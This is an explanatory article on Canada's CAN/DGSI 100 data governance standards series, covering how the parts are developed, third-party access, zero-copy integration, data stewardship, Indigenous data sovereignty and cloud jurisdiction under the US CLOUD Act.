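# The CAN/CIOSC 100 Data Governance Standards of Canada's Digital Governance Council

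## What the series is and how its parts are made

CAN/DGSI 100 is a series of voluntary Canadian standards on data governance, the rules by which an organization decides who may collect, hold, use and share data and who is responsible for it. The series was originally called CAN/CIOSC 100, and both names are still used. Each numbered part is a separate document that an organization can adopt without the others. Part 1 covers security measures that stay with data wherever the data goes. Part 11, the highest number so far, covers the personal information that charities and other community services keep on the people they help. The Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) in Ottawa publishes the standards and offers them as free downloads.

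### The publisher and the change of name

The letters CIOSC stood for the CIO Strategy Council, a member-based non-profit that brings together executives from Canadian business, government and the voluntary sector. On 30 January 2023, the organization took its present name, Digital Governance Council (DGC), and set up DGSI as a division to write standards (Digital Governance Council, 2023). In August 2024, DGSI listed seven published parts under the new prefix, CAN/DGSI, but still listed Part 9 as CAN/CIOSC 100-9. So CAN/CIOSC 100-2 and CAN/DGSI 100-2 are the same part, possibly at different stages of revision.

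That list comes from the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Request for Recognition as a Standard Setter* (2024), an application to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. DGSI attached DGC's charter and its own rulebook, the Standards Setting Directives, which together set out how funding and decision-making work. DGC membership costs an organization $20,000 a year and includes the right to sit on the Standards Policy Committee, which approves projects, sets review cycles and appoints committee chairs. Non-members can also sit on this committee for a fee. The technical committees, which draft and vote on the standards, are free and open to anyone. DGC also certifies organizations against digital governance standards, which gives it an interest in their content, so the directives bar DGSI from any part in certification.

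The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) sits above both. It is a Crown corporation that Parliament established in 1970, according to its *Canadian Standards Development Program Overview* (2015). SCC accredits the bodies that write standards and sets the procedure they must follow, but it does not write DGSI's standards itself.

### "National Standard", "minimum" and "voluntary"

The parts of the series carry the title National Standard of Canada. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) currently defines a National Standard in its rulebook, *Exigences et lignes directrices du CCN* (Conseil canadien des normes, 2025), as one that an accredited body has developed in line with SCC's requirements. Those requirements deal mostly with procedure, such as public notice, a balanced committee, time for comment and a recorded vote. Because they do not require evidence that organizations that adopt a standard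 have fewer breaches or treat people's data better, the title is weak evidence that a standard works well, though it is good evidence of how the standard was developed.

Several parts set "minimum requirements". An organization that claims to conform must meet all of them and may do more. In INGN's *Gouvernance des données* (2025), the French text of Part 11 (INGN is DGSI's French abbreviation), these requirements include a data governance plan, a named person who oversees it, and regular audits. The plan can be part of another plan the organization already has. SCC prefers requirements of this sort, which specify a result and leave the means open, and it wants them to be measurable where assessors will check organizations against them.

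Standards are typically voluntary in that government does not enforce them, according to the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI). However, a buyer can write one into a tender, a customer can insist on a certificate, and a regulator can make one binding by citing it in a regulation. DGC members may also commit to adopting a standard. DGSI adds that an organization that ignores a relevant voluntary standard could face a lawsuit. Keith Jansa, who ran the CIO Strategy Council when Part 2 first came out, told Research Money's *New national standard for data governance published* that the council was developing the standards "to help inform public policy and future regulation".

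### From proposal to publication

Anyone may propose a standard to DGSI. The Standards Policy Committee then considers whether it is needed and whether another body is already doing the work. If the committee agrees to proceed, DGSI posts a notice of intent on the public notification system of the Standards Council of Canada (SCC). The notice for Part 11, SCC's *Data governance for the delivery of community and human services*, gave the standard's number, project type ("New Standard"), subject codes and draft scope. Other standards bodies watch these notices, and one that sees its own work duplicated can start a resolution procedure before anyone has put much effort into the new standard.

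The project next went to Technical Committee 1 (TC 1), DGSI's committee on data governance. DGSI sorts committee members into four categories (users, producers, governments or regulators, and general interest), and each must be smaller than the other three combined. In May 2024, Darryl Kingston, DGSI's executive director, chaired TC 1. The directives allow staff to chair committees, but this arrangement put the person who manages the institute in charge of testing for consensus.

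INGN records in the introduction that more than 260 experts belonged to TC 1 when it produced Part 11. Eight volunteers from non-profit organizations drafted the text, the wider committee commented, and a voting group of 15 approved it: four producers, three people from government or regulators, four users and four community representatives. DGSI promises on its website that "all members have a vote", which is hard to reconcile with a voting group of 15.

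For consensus, the Digital Governance Standards Institute requires more than half of the participants to vote in favour, at least two-thirds of the votes cast to be in favour, and no more than a quarter to be negative. If all 15 members of a group like Part 11's vote yes or no, the limit on negative votes is the strictest requirement. Four negative votes would block the text, so it needs twelve in favour, whereas the two-thirds rule alone would require ten. SCC's own voting rule has no such limit on negative votes. The committee must also answer each negative vote, either by changing the draft or by giving the voter its reasons for not doing so.

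Before final approval, the public gets at least 60 days to comment, or 45 if there is an urgent health, safety or environmental problem. The committee must consider every comment.

People usually call the last step SCC approval. In 2015, SCC did approve each text. A standards body sent it a file of evidence, answered any queries within three business days, and published once it had an approval letter. SCC now also offers accredited bodies a status that lets them declare their own conformity and publish a text as a National Standard on that basis. The public record doesn't show whether DGSI holds this status. The 2023 edition of DGSI's directives describes only an internal check, in which a reviewer who took no part in the drafting compares the project with SCC's requirements. DGSI then publishes the standard and sends SCC a copy. So SCC may well have approved the procedure behind a given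 part without examining the part itself.

The Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) says its process takes months rather than years, but the second edition of Part 8 took longer. DGSI's *Beyond Borders* announced a public review from 28 November 2024 to 31 January 2025. The edition was published on 8 July 2026, more than 17 months after comments closed.

### Maintenance, and the case of Part 1

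SCC expects a standards body to give notice of a review within five years of publication and to schedule the resulting work within three years after that. DGSI's own deadlines are shorter but inconsistent. Its directives allow up to five years between reviews, Part 11 is due for review within two years, and, according to the website, every standard is reviewed annually.

A review can end in reaffirmation, revision, a new edition or withdrawal. In a reaffirmation, the committee confirms that the standard remains valid without technical change, as it did for Part 4 in 2025, according to *CAN/DGSI 100-4* (2023) from the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI). A revision changes technical content within the existing edition. DGSI revised Part 7 this way, and its *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada* calls the result the first revision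 to the first edition. A new edition keeps the standard's number but takes a new date. DGSI withdrew its English-French lexicon, CAN/DGSI 117, and replaced it with a live glossary, according to DGSI's *CAN/DGSI 117* (2023). Part 11 had taken its definition of data sensitivity from that lexicon.

Part 1 is the latest part of the series to undergo maintenance. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026) lists a public review from 14 July to 14 September 2026. The outcome is not on record. The institute's undated catalogue entry, *CAN/DGSI 100-1* (2020), lists the part as a first edition, "2020, Reaffirmed 2024", and does not mention the 2026 review. At the pace the committee kept with Part 8, a decision could take until 2028.

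Sources disagree about whether Part 1 was reaffirmed or revised in the previous round. DGSI lists it as reaffirmed in 2024, which would mean no technical change. On 22 October of that year, the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Revised National Standard for Data-Centric Security* (2024) told privacy professionals that DGSI had published a "revised" standard. The edition number doesn't show which label is correct, because a first edition remains a first edition after either a reaffirmation or a revision. DGSI's label is probably right, because DGSI is the publisher and the Privacy and Access Council named no requirement that had changed. But DGSI also uses these terms loosely. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *CAN/DGSI 100-5* (2023) lists Part 5 as both a second edition and "Revised 2026", which are separate outcomes in SCC's vocabulary.

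### The eleven parts

Some parts have changed so much that an old citation can mislead, and Part 6 has changed the most. It began in 2021 as a specification on digital contact tracing at work, which IT World Canada's *CIO Strategy Council seeking input on proposed standards* covered during the comment period. It was still about contact tracing and monitoring when it became a National Standard on 31 October 2022, the date given in the Standards Council of Canada's *CAN/CIOSC 100-6:2022* (2022). The second edition covers nearly everything an employer might know about its staff. *CAN/DGSI 100-6* (2025), from the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI), dates that edition to 2025, although DGSI was already using the new title in August 2024.

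Part 9 had been published by February 2023, when ITREALMS (2023) reported on it under the title "Zero-Copy Integration". It is now called "Data Collaboration Framework", the title used in the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI)'s *Publication of CAN/DGSI 100-9, Revised Edition*. Part 8 was called "Framework for Geo-Residency and Sovereignty" and is now "Framework for Digital Sovereignty", the title used in Lexpert's *DGSI expands guidance for emerging technologies in revised national standard*. DGSI's July 2026 work program records the new edition of Part 8 but still uses the old title.

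The record of first-publication dates is incomplete, so "by" in the table marks the earliest date at which a dated source shows the part as published. The year for Part 2 comes from a citation in Part 11 and may refer to a later edition rather than the first.

| Part | Current title | First published | Current version | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data Centric Security | 2020 | First edition, reaffirmed 2024; under review in 2026 | Protection attached to the data |
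| 2 | Third-Party Access to Data | 2022, as cited in Part 11 | Revision 1, 2024 | Controls on outside access |
| 3 | Privacy Enhancing Data De-identification Framework (planned) | No publication on record | None | Removing identities from data |
| 4 | Scalable Remote Access Infrastructure | 2023 | First edition, reaffirmed 2025 | Secure remote work |
| 5 | Health Data and Information Capability Framework | 2023 | Second edition, 2026 | Self-assessment by health information organizations |
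| 6 | Responsible Governance of Employee Information | 2022 (2021 as a specification) | Second edition, 2025 | Employers' data on their workers |
| 7 | Operating Model for Responsible Data Stewardship | By August 2024 | First edition, first revision | Duties of bodies that steward data |
| 8 | Framework for Digital Sovereignty | By August 2024 | Second edition, July 2026 | Control of data despite foreign laws and suppliers |
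| 9 | Data Collaboration Framework | By February 2023 | Revised edition | Sharing data without making copies |
| 10 | Data Governance in Human Research | Not established | In development in CPA Ontario's list, described below | Data from research on people |
| 11 | Delivery of Community and Human Services | 2025 | First edition, May 2025 | Personal information in social services |

### What became of Part 3

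DGSI did have a Part 3 in development. CPA Ontario's *Mastering Digital Assurance in the Age of AI*, a guide from the province's professional body for accountants, lists it among the standards in development, assigned to TC 1 and titled "Privacy enhancing data de-identification framework". De-identification means altering data so that they no longer point to particular people. The guide is undated, but it mentions an event of December 2023 and lists as unfinished several standards that DGSI had published by August 2024. Part 3 was therefore still in development at some point between those dates.

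Then it drops out of sight. DGSI's published list of August 2024 goes from Part 2 to Part 4, and the work program of July 2026 has no Part 3 at any stage. (The same program also lacks Part 0, a planned code of practice for the whole series.)

A plausible explanation for the gap is that CSA Group, a much larger Canadian standards body, published *CSA ISO/IEC 27559:24* in 2024. This standard is the Canadian adoption of a 2022 international standard and has the same title DGSI had planned to use. SCC tells accredited bodies to avoid duplicating each other and to build on international standards where these exist, so a second Canadian text on the same framework would have been hard to justify. However, no source connects the CSA Group publication to the gap, and DGSI has given no public reason for it. DGSI may equally have dropped the project for lack of support, which its directives allow, or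 postponed it.

### The 2021 roadmap

The series developed alongside a federal attempt to plan data governance standardization as a whole. In 2019, after the government launched its Digital Charter, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) convened a Data Governance Standardization Collaborative of more than 220 people from government, industry, civil society, Indigenous organizations, universities and standards bodies. Their work led to SCC's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* in 2021. The roadmap makes 35 recommendations under the themes of quality, trust and ethics, and SCC intended standards bodies and other partners to carry them out over about five years.

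Part 1 was already out by then, so the series cannot have started as a response to the roadmap. Later parts do cover some of the same subjects. One of the four working groups dealt with data access, sharing and retention, as do Parts 2 and 9, but this overlap does not prove influence. The roadmap's executive summary does not mention CAN/CIOSC 100. Any citation would be in the annexes, which are more than 200 pages long and include a gap analysis and a long list of published standards.

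## Securing data and controlling who can use it

Parts 1, 2, 4 and 9 deal with protecting data and controlling access to it. The clauses of Part 9 appear in full in an international version. Public descriptions of Parts 1, 2 and 4 give their subjects but not the wording of their requirements.

### Part 1: systems that protect data

Data-centric security protects the file itself, so the protection continues after someone sends the file elsewhere. For example, an encrypted file remains unreadable to anyone without the key. Guarding the network or building that holds a file protects it only while it stays there.

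In its catalogue, the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) says Part 1 sets out the "characteristics and attributes required of data protection systems". These include measures for data on a server and for data moving between IT systems or organizations. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada adds a third state, data in use, and says the requirements apply to "products and services". Part 1 therefore seems to be mainly a specification for security tools, and a buyer could use it to compare them.

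Data in use is harder to protect than data at rest or in transit. Software normally has to decrypt data before computing with it, so encrypting the disk or the network connection no longer protects it. An organization can still restrict who has access and which programs may run, or isolate the computation in special hardware. Neither description of Part 1 lists the attributes, so it is unclear which of these methods, if any, the standard requires.

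### Part 2: access by third parties

Part 2 deals with deciding whether outside people and organizations should have access to data. The CIO Strategy Council published it in May 2020, while another standard on "data protection of digital assets", apparently Part 1, was still awaiting approval. Research Money reported that more than 100 experts sat on the committee that prepared Part 2, and that Navdeep Bains, then the federal innovation minister, welcomed it as guidance for businesses. IT World Canada's *CIO Strategy Council director says its new standards needed* described a 10-page document covering organizational management, risk management, access control and confidentiality.

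The Digital Governance Standards Institute said in its application to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that its standards on third-party access emphasize security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Auditors use the same five categories in SOC 2 reports, which many service companies give customers as evidence of their controls. A supplier with such a report would probably find much of Part 2 familiar.

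INGN's French text of Part 11 includes two of Part 2's definitions. A data subject is a person or entity whose data is processed, so Part 2 covers more than personal information. Data security consists of the processes, policies and procedures that are applied, communicated, followed and monitored to protect confidentiality and integrity, so a written policy that nobody monitors is not enough.

The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Digital Governance Glossary* explains access control more fully, although it does not tie the terms to Part 2. A "data requestor", which may be a third party, asks the data owner for data. An access control policy records the conditions for allowing or refusing the request. The organization checks the user's identity and grants permissions that fit the user's role. An audit log then records activity in enough detail to reconstruct what happened.

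Less evidence is available on how Part 2 deals with ending access. In the US application, the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) cited Part 2 for granting and controlling access, but cited other standards for letting consumers revoke it and for limiting what recipients do with the data. Part 2 may have little on either subject, but the citations are weak evidence because DGSI matched standards to topics loosely. For example, it also listed Part 4, on remote work, as a safeguard against screen scraping, in which a company uses a customer's password to collect data from the customer's bank account.

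### Would Part 2 have helped Sidewalk Labs?

Part 2 came out the same month Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, cancelled its plan for a "smart city" district on Toronto's waterfront. Keith Jansa of the CIO Strategy Council told IT World Canada that standards like this one could have helped Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto, the public agency behind the project, agree much faster on matters such as third-party access. He also told Research Money that national standards would have helped resolve the project's privacy and security concerns.

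The project's early documents partly support him. According to IT World Canada, Waterfront Toronto's request for proposals included almost nothing about third-party access to people's data or about standards that bidders would have to meet. If Part 2 had existed, the agency could have made it a condition of bidding, and both sides would have started from a text that neither had written. Instead, Sidewalk Labs proposed an "urban data trust" to calm public fears, and the idea failed after privacy experts objected.

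But the trust was an attempt to settle a larger question, namely who should control the data collected in the district. Part 2 starts from an organization that already holds data and covers how it lets others in. It would not have settled whether to collect data in public spaces at all, or whom to trust with it. (Part 7, on data stewardship, comes closer to that second question.)

Part 2 probably would not have saved the project either. Sidewalk Labs' chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, gave "unprecedented economic uncertainty" from the pandemic as the main reason for cancelling it. Jansa's claim that agreement would have come sooner is plausible only for third-party access. His broader claim about privacy and security concerns is only partly right, because Part 2 would not have settled who should control the data. Neither article gives an example of a standard having either effect, and Jansa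 was promoting his own organization's work.

### Part 4: remote work

The Digital Governance Standards Institute says Part 4 "encompasses and extends" the requirements of Parts 1 and 2, so an organization that adopts Part 4 also adopts the substance of the other two.

The extension covers staff who connect from home, sometimes on their own laptops. The employer may not control either the device or the network, as it can in an office, so these employees can pose some of the same problems as a third party.

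The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *National Standard on Scalable Remote Access Infrastructure Reaffirmed* lists "zero trust" and "least privilege" among the controls in Part 4. Zero trust means that a system checks every request, even one from inside the organization's network. Least privilege means that each person gets only the access their job requires. Part 4 also covers unsecured devices, audits, and the secure onboarding and offboarding of workers. Offboarding is the clearest reference to ending access in the public descriptions of Parts 1, 2 and 4, but it concerns workers, not outside firms.

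Part 4 is also meant to let an organization expand or shrink the capacity of its remote systems quickly, including when staff suddenly have to work from home. It describes general practices and leaves the choice of products open. However, DGSI's announcement refers to "cloud-based" infrastructure, so Part 4 may be less neutral about the type of system than about the supplier.

### Part 9: how zero-copy integration works

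All these controls become harder to apply as copies of the data multiply. In a typical organization, the sales, billing and support applications each have their own database, and integration software copies changes from one to another. If every application exchanges data with every other, five applications need 10 links and 20 need 190. Each database also has its own access rules, so a restriction in one may not apply in another.

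Part 9's remedy is for applications to share one physical copy of the data under one set of access rules, so "zero-copy" means no additional copies. ISO and IEC, the two bodies that publish most international technology standards, adopted DGSI's text as *Information technology — Data governance — Data collaboration framework* (2025). The table shows the difference zero-copy makes in practice.

| Task | With a copy in each application | With zero-copy integration |
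|---|---|---|
| Add an application | Create a database and link it to the others | Connect the application to the shared data |
| Change who may see a field | Change the rules in every application | Change one rule attached to the data |
| Delete a customer's record | Find and delete every copy | Delete the shared record |
| Find out who used a record | Combine logs from several systems | Check the usage records for the shared data |

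The six subclauses of clause 4 contain the recommendations. Under 4.1, an organization's governing body should avoid giving each new application its own database. Applications can still arrange the data in their own schemas, so billing and support don't have to use the same model.

Under 4.2, people and applications work on the shared data in real time, within limits that the data owner sets. Where possible, the owner should be able to set a limit for a single cell in a table. The limits should still apply when data is shared with another organization's systems.

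Subclause 4.3 organizes ownership around business processes, such as handling orders, and lets an owner give a third-party custodian temporary, revocable control over access. The custodian can be an "intelligent agent", so an AI system could decide who sees the data. The subclause's only safeguards for that case are that the control is temporary and the owner can revoke it.

Under subclause 4.4, organizations should put access rules in the metadata, the data that describes other data, rather than in each application's code. A rule that hides customers' incomes from support staff would then apply in every application those staff use. Organizations should also use metadata to reduce the amount of complex code they write (4.5) and design applications as modules that they can add or replace without copying or moving the data (4.6).

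One difficulty is that each organization decides for itself who the "rightful owner" is. The introduction to the ISO/IEC text lists customers, citizens and team leaders as examples. If a company names a team leader as the owner, Part 9 gives its customers no direct control.

The other is that one wrong permission in a shared system takes effect in every application at once. A note in 4.4 partly addresses this by describing metadata controls as an addition to existing layers of security, not a replacement.

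### What changed in Part 9 after 2023

The 2023 edition specified "minimum requirements for zero-copy integration", according to the scope in the Standards Council of Canada's *CAN/CIOSC 100-9:2023* (2023). The ISO/IEC text changes these to "minimum recommendations", and every numbered provision in clause 4 uses "should" instead of "shall", the word standards normally use for a requirement. An organization could ignore several provisions without breaching a requirement, so a claim to conform is hard to test.

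Unlike the 2023 version, the later text also excludes from its scope exchanges of data and managing how people use data, for example in AI applications. It refers readers to ISO/IEC 5207 and ISO/IEC 5212 for guidance on data use. The introduction mentions only a clearer title and minor changes to definitions, so either DGSI made the other changes in its 2024 revision without listing them or they were made during international adoption.

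The Canadian text was then open for comment until 20 January 2026, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Data Governance Standard up for review and comment* (2025). In an undated announcement of a revised edition, the Digital Governance Standards Institute says the new text aligns with the international one and lists much the same principles. The institute also promises "strict control over data access, usage, and lineage", although the international text excludes the management of data usage. The announcement does not make clear whether the recommendations have become requirements again.

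### An illustration: a lender and an outside firm

The following example is the author's own and does not come from the standards. A lender hires an outside firm to train a model that flags transactions likely to be fraudulent. The firm needs the dates and amounts of past transactions and labels showing which were fraudulent, but it does not need customers' names.

Part 1 applies to the systems that protect the records. The lender might encrypt the records in storage and on the way to the training program. But the program has to read them during training, so the lender also needs to protect data in use. The lender could run the firm's program on its own computers and prevent the firm's staff from downloading anything.

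Part 2 applies to the relationship with the firm. Following its four headings, the lender might put a manager in charge of the arrangement, assess the risk of a leak or misuse, limit access to named staff, and bind them to confidentiality. It should also keep a log and set an end date.

Under Part 9's zero-copy integration, the lender gives the training program permission to read only the dates, amounts and fraud labels in its shared records. Once the lender withdraws that permission, the program can read no more, and the firm should have no file left to delete. Without Part 9, the lender might send the firm a file and have to trust the firm to delete it.

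The firm still has the model, though. During training, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until those predictions fit the records. Withdrawing access does not reverse these adjustments, and neither does the lender later deleting a customer's record. Some models also memorize individual training examples, which outsiders can sometimes extract. The surest way to remove a customer's influence is to retrain the model without their record.

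The lender therefore needs a contract that covers the model as well as the data. It should state who owns the model, whether the firm may use it for other lenders, and when the firm must retrain or destroy it. DGSI 126, a Digital Governance Standards Institute standard outside this series, may help. It sets baseline requirements for firms that sell machine-learning services to financial institutions, and the institute cites it as a source of limits on how such firms use and keep data.

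### Training data and trained models

Part 9 treats AI systems mainly as users of data, alongside people and other software. The ISO/IEC text has no clause on choosing or documenting training data, on a model's outputs, or on removing data from a trained model. The public descriptions of Parts 1, 2 and 4 do not mention these subjects either, but the descriptions are brief, and the parts themselves may cover them.

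The omission weakens one of the main arguments for Part 9. Its introduction gives the difficulty of deleting data as a reason to stop copying it. But a model that has memorized a record is, in effect, a partial copy that the owner's access rules do not control. Part 9 is meant to eliminate data silos, which are separate stores of data, but the definition of a silo covers storage for "operational data" and does not clearly include a model's parameters.

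It is also uncertain whether zero-copy integration is practical for training. A training program may read the same records many times, so engineers often copy them close to the processors for speed. They also tend to keep a fixed snapshot so that they can reproduce a result even if the underlying data changes. Checking permissions cell by cell could slow the process further. The ISO/IEC text acknowledges that zero-copy "may not be viable" where performance, delays or security barriers are a problem. It gives offline systems and "edge AI" (models that run on local devices) as examples, but does not mention training.

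Supporters answer that organizations can adopt the approach one new project at a time, without replacing existing systems. The Digital Governance Council and the Data Collaboration Alliance, a non-profit that promotes zero-copy integration, made this case in an announcement carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *‘Zero-Copy Integration’ Innovation Framework published as National Standard of Canada* (2023). They listed "AI/ML operationalization" among the suitable projects, but that phrase usually means deploying a model, not training it, and the announcement includes no test of model training. It quotes Dan DeMers, a member of the technical committee, on "accelerated delivery times for developers". DeMers was also chief executive of Cinchy, a data software company, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

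Part 9 partly addresses the snapshot problem. One of its core principles is automatic versioning, so engineers could return to an earlier version of the shared data without keeping their own file. Versioning does not help with speed, but the lender's fraud model might still be practical, since such a model can be small enough to train on the lender's own systems. A large model trained across many machines would probably need at least a temporary copy, and the lender would then have to make sure that the firm deleted it.

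## Stewardship, sovereignty and personal data in particular settings

Access controls work only if someone has the authority to set them. Part 7 covers how an organization should exercise that authority and its duties to the people whose data it holds. Part 8 covers foreign governments and suppliers that could override that authority. Parts 5, 6, 10 and 11 apply to data about patients, employees, research participants and people who use social services.

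### Part 7: what a data institution must do and disclose

Part 7 calls a body that looks after data a "data institution". The scope in the Standards Council of Canada's *Data governance* takes in any legal entity that "collects, retains, uses, destroys, or discloses data with another entity or individual", which covers most organizations, not just the specialized ones the term suggests, such as research data banks.

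The requirements came from research, mostly on health data. In 2020, a Canadian team published 12 "minimum specifications", rules that leave organizations as free as possible in how they comply. Paprica, Crichlow and colleagues tested these with 23 organizations and expanded the list to 15, as reported in *Essential requirements for the governance and management of data trusts, data repositories* (2023). DGSI joined the project and based Part 7 on the results. It published Part 7 in July 2022 and amended it a year later. The 15 specifications are therefore a good guide to what Part 7 requires, though its clauses may word them differently.

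Under the specifications, an institution must obey the law, explain why its work is necessary or beneficial, and have a governance body that is accountable for its decisions. It needs policies for the whole life of the data, including security, risk and documentation. Before using the data, people must complete privacy and security training and acknowledge that breaking the rules may have consequences. The institution must also consult the public and make separate efforts to reach groups that a decision particularly affects.

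It must be open about its purpose, the members of its governance body, the data it holds, and who may use which data for what purposes. The tests showed that this list has to be specific. When asked how they met an earlier, vaguer transparency rule, most of the 23 organizations gave a link to their website without saying where the information was, and some named a hospital or university board with no obvious connection to decisions about data.

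The institution must also be transparent about "other information that is requested", an open-ended requirement that could conflict with privacy. That may be why the 2026 revision, according to the Digital Governance Standards Institute, clarifies clause 4.3.4 on public disclosure and "the priority of handling sensitive or personal information". The Institute's announcement does not explain what takes priority over what.

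Paprica and colleagues used a strict standard for what counted as essential, so they left some useful practices off the list. One was the ability to withdraw a person's data on request. An institution without this ability could still meet all 15 specifications, unless the law required it. There is also little evidence on how the specifications would work for businesses. The project team came mostly from public and non-profit bodies in Canada and the United States, and it planned a separate project to study companies.

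### Who answers for an AI agent?

The 2026 revision also changed the definition of a data institution to recognize that "at times it may be AI agents that are performing data steward activities". An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to INGN's French text of Part 11, stewardship includes deciding who has access to data, for what purposes and for whose benefit. An agent acting as steward at a health data bank, for example, might therefore read researchers' applications and release records to those it approves.

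If the agent releases the wrong records, the data bank is accountable. Part 7 applies to legal entities, which software is not, and the specifications require a governance body that is accountable for decisions. However, DGSI made the change in a definition, and its announcement mentions no new duty to supervise an agent, log its decisions or reverse them. It also doesn't say how the data bank and the agent's supplier should share responsibility. If the supplier updated the underlying model and the agent started approving requests it used to refuse, the data bank would still be accountable to the public, and could recover its losses only if its contract with the supplier allowed it.

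The rules for data users are also hard to apply to an agent. Among the 23 organizations, the most common penalties for misuse were withdrawing access and notifying others, such as funders. Withdrawing access stops an agent, but notifying a funder puts pressure only on the people responsible for it. Agents need an equivalent of user training, too. Paprica and colleagues favoured testing people on realistic situations, such as whether to lend a password to a colleague who is waiting for paperwork. An institution could test an agent in similar situations before giving it access.

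The committee responsible for Part 7 has another project that may help, CAN/DGSI 144. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's work program shows it at a very early stage since May 2026. Its title includes "Authority-Bound Execution", which suggests a check that a system acts only within the authority someone has given it.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Paprica and colleagues believed Part 7 was the first national standard to require respect for Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves. They expected an institution to find out whether it holds such data and, if so, to take direction from the nations concerned. Many of the organizations they studied were only beginning to do this.

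In 2026, DGSI added a reference to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC) to clause 4.3.6. FNIGC promotes the OCAP principles, under which First Nations own, control, access and possess their data. According to the Government of Canada (2022), the principles date from 1998, when the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey recognized them.

OCAP addresses collective rights over data, which individual consent cannot protect. FNIGC (2022) lists "individual versus collective rights" among the systemic problems in how Canada manages information. Suppose a research institute removes the names from a survey and publishes addiction rates for one First Nation. Even if every participant agreed to take part and none can be identified, the whole community may face stigma, and its government had no say.

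An institution can use the new reference to find guidance, but an assessor has no test of what counts as respect. A single test would be hard to write, because FNIGC's *A First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2020) envisions each First Nation achieving data sovereignty "in alignment with its distinct worldview". OCAP is specific to First Nations, so an institution with Inuit or Métis data needs other guidance for that data.

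### Part 8: the method in four steps

Part 8 began as a standard on "jurisdictional risks", such as a foreign court ordering a cloud company to hand over a customer's data. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *Data Governance* (2023), the first edition was meant for organizations that already had procedures for managing risk, and it did not specify which security controls to use. The four steps below follow that scope, using a hypothetical hospital as an example.

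1. **Classify the data.** The hospital separates patient records from less sensitive material, such as cafeteria menus.
2. **Model the threats.** It works out who might want the records and how they could get them, for instance through a cloud supplier.
3. **Identify risks from foreign law.** It finds out which countries' laws bind that supplier and what those laws allow.
4. **Choose mitigations.** It decides what to do about each risk, and might leave the menus where they are.

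The third step is easy to get wrong, because the location of the data does not settle which laws apply.

### Why storage in Canada is not enough

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody or control", wherever the data is. *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm BLG, explains that the order can also reach a Canadian subsidiary if its US parent has enough control over it. Moving the hospital's records from Virginia to Montreal therefore does little to protect them from such an order if the same American company still controls them.

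A supplier that is wholly owned and managed in Canada generally falls outside the CLOUD Act, according to BLG. But CJME reported that a Treasury Board paper of October 2025 warned that neither Canadian storage nor a Canadian supplier guarantees protection from foreign courts, because providers must follow the laws of every country where they operate.

Canadian courts may also demand data from companies abroad, as an Ontario case shows. In a national security investigation, police obtained an order for customer information linked to four internet addresses hosted in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The order named the French cloud company OVH and its Canadian subsidiary. The parent company said that it did not operate in Canada and that French law prohibited it from complying. The judge upheld the order, finding that the company had a "virtual presence" in Canada and faced little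 real risk of prosecution in France.

A Canadian lawyer who handles police demands for data criticized the ruling in the blog post *What digital sovereignty?* (2025). France had offered to speed up a request under its legal assistance treaty with Canada, so the police had another way to get the information. The lawyer also warned that Canada could not object on principle if other countries did the same to Canadian companies. The case was under appeal in December 2025. If the reasoning stands and foreign courts adopt it, a Canadian cloud company with customers abroad could receive a similar order.

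Such orders may still be too rare to justify strict rules for all data. British Columbia dropped its toughest residency requirements in 2021 so that public bodies could use modern tools. Mondaq's *Data sovereignty looking to the past* argues that the old rules had become unsustainable given the "low likelihood" of a foreign demand for public-sector data. That is a good reason not to protect cafeteria menus as strictly as patient records, but a weaker reason to relax the rules for records whose disclosure would do serious harm.

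The hospital has several options for sensitive data. *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud*, a Government of Canada white paper from around 2018, compared them for federal departments. The government has since published a newer framework, but the trade-offs still apply.

| Measure | Benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Store data in Canada | Helps keep the data available | Foreign laws can still bind the supplier |
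| Encrypt data and keep the keys | The supplier cannot read the stored data | Software usually has to decrypt data to process it |
| Keep real data in-house and put realistic substitutes in the cloud | Sensitive data never reaches the supplier | Some functions may not work |
| Require the supplier to report any access | The customer may learn of a foreign order | Foreign law may forbid the supplier to report it |
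| Have a domestic company control access | The cloud supplier cannot get in alone | Untested in court, as far as the government knew |

Encryption is the most effective protection against a court order. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a report by the US think tank ITIF, points out that a government cannot make a supplier turn over data that the supplier has no technical means of accessing. But data in use remains hard to protect, as with Part 1.

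### From geo-residency to digital sovereignty

The 2026 edition keeps the four steps, but an organization now assesses its ability to "protect, control and govern" its infrastructure and technologies as well as its data, according to DGSI's *Framework for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), the catalogue entry for the revised part. The Digital Governance Council's *Digital sovereignty and economic security* says organizations need to know who can "access, operate, alter or withdraw" what they depend on. A hospital's encrypted patient records might be safe from a foreign warrant, for example, but its work would still be disrupted if its supplier shut down the appointment system.

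Lexpert reported that the new edition also separates national from organizational sovereignty. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a federal briefing for ministers, illustrates the national kind, covering Canada's jurisdiction over data, its control of digital services, and its freedom from dominant or foreign-controlled suppliers. A decision can strengthen one kind of sovereignty without strengthening the other. If the hospital adds a second American supplier as a backup, it becomes less dependent on the first, but Canada is no less dependent on American companies. If it moves everything to one small Canadian supplier, it supports the domestic industry but may be more exposed if that supplier fails.

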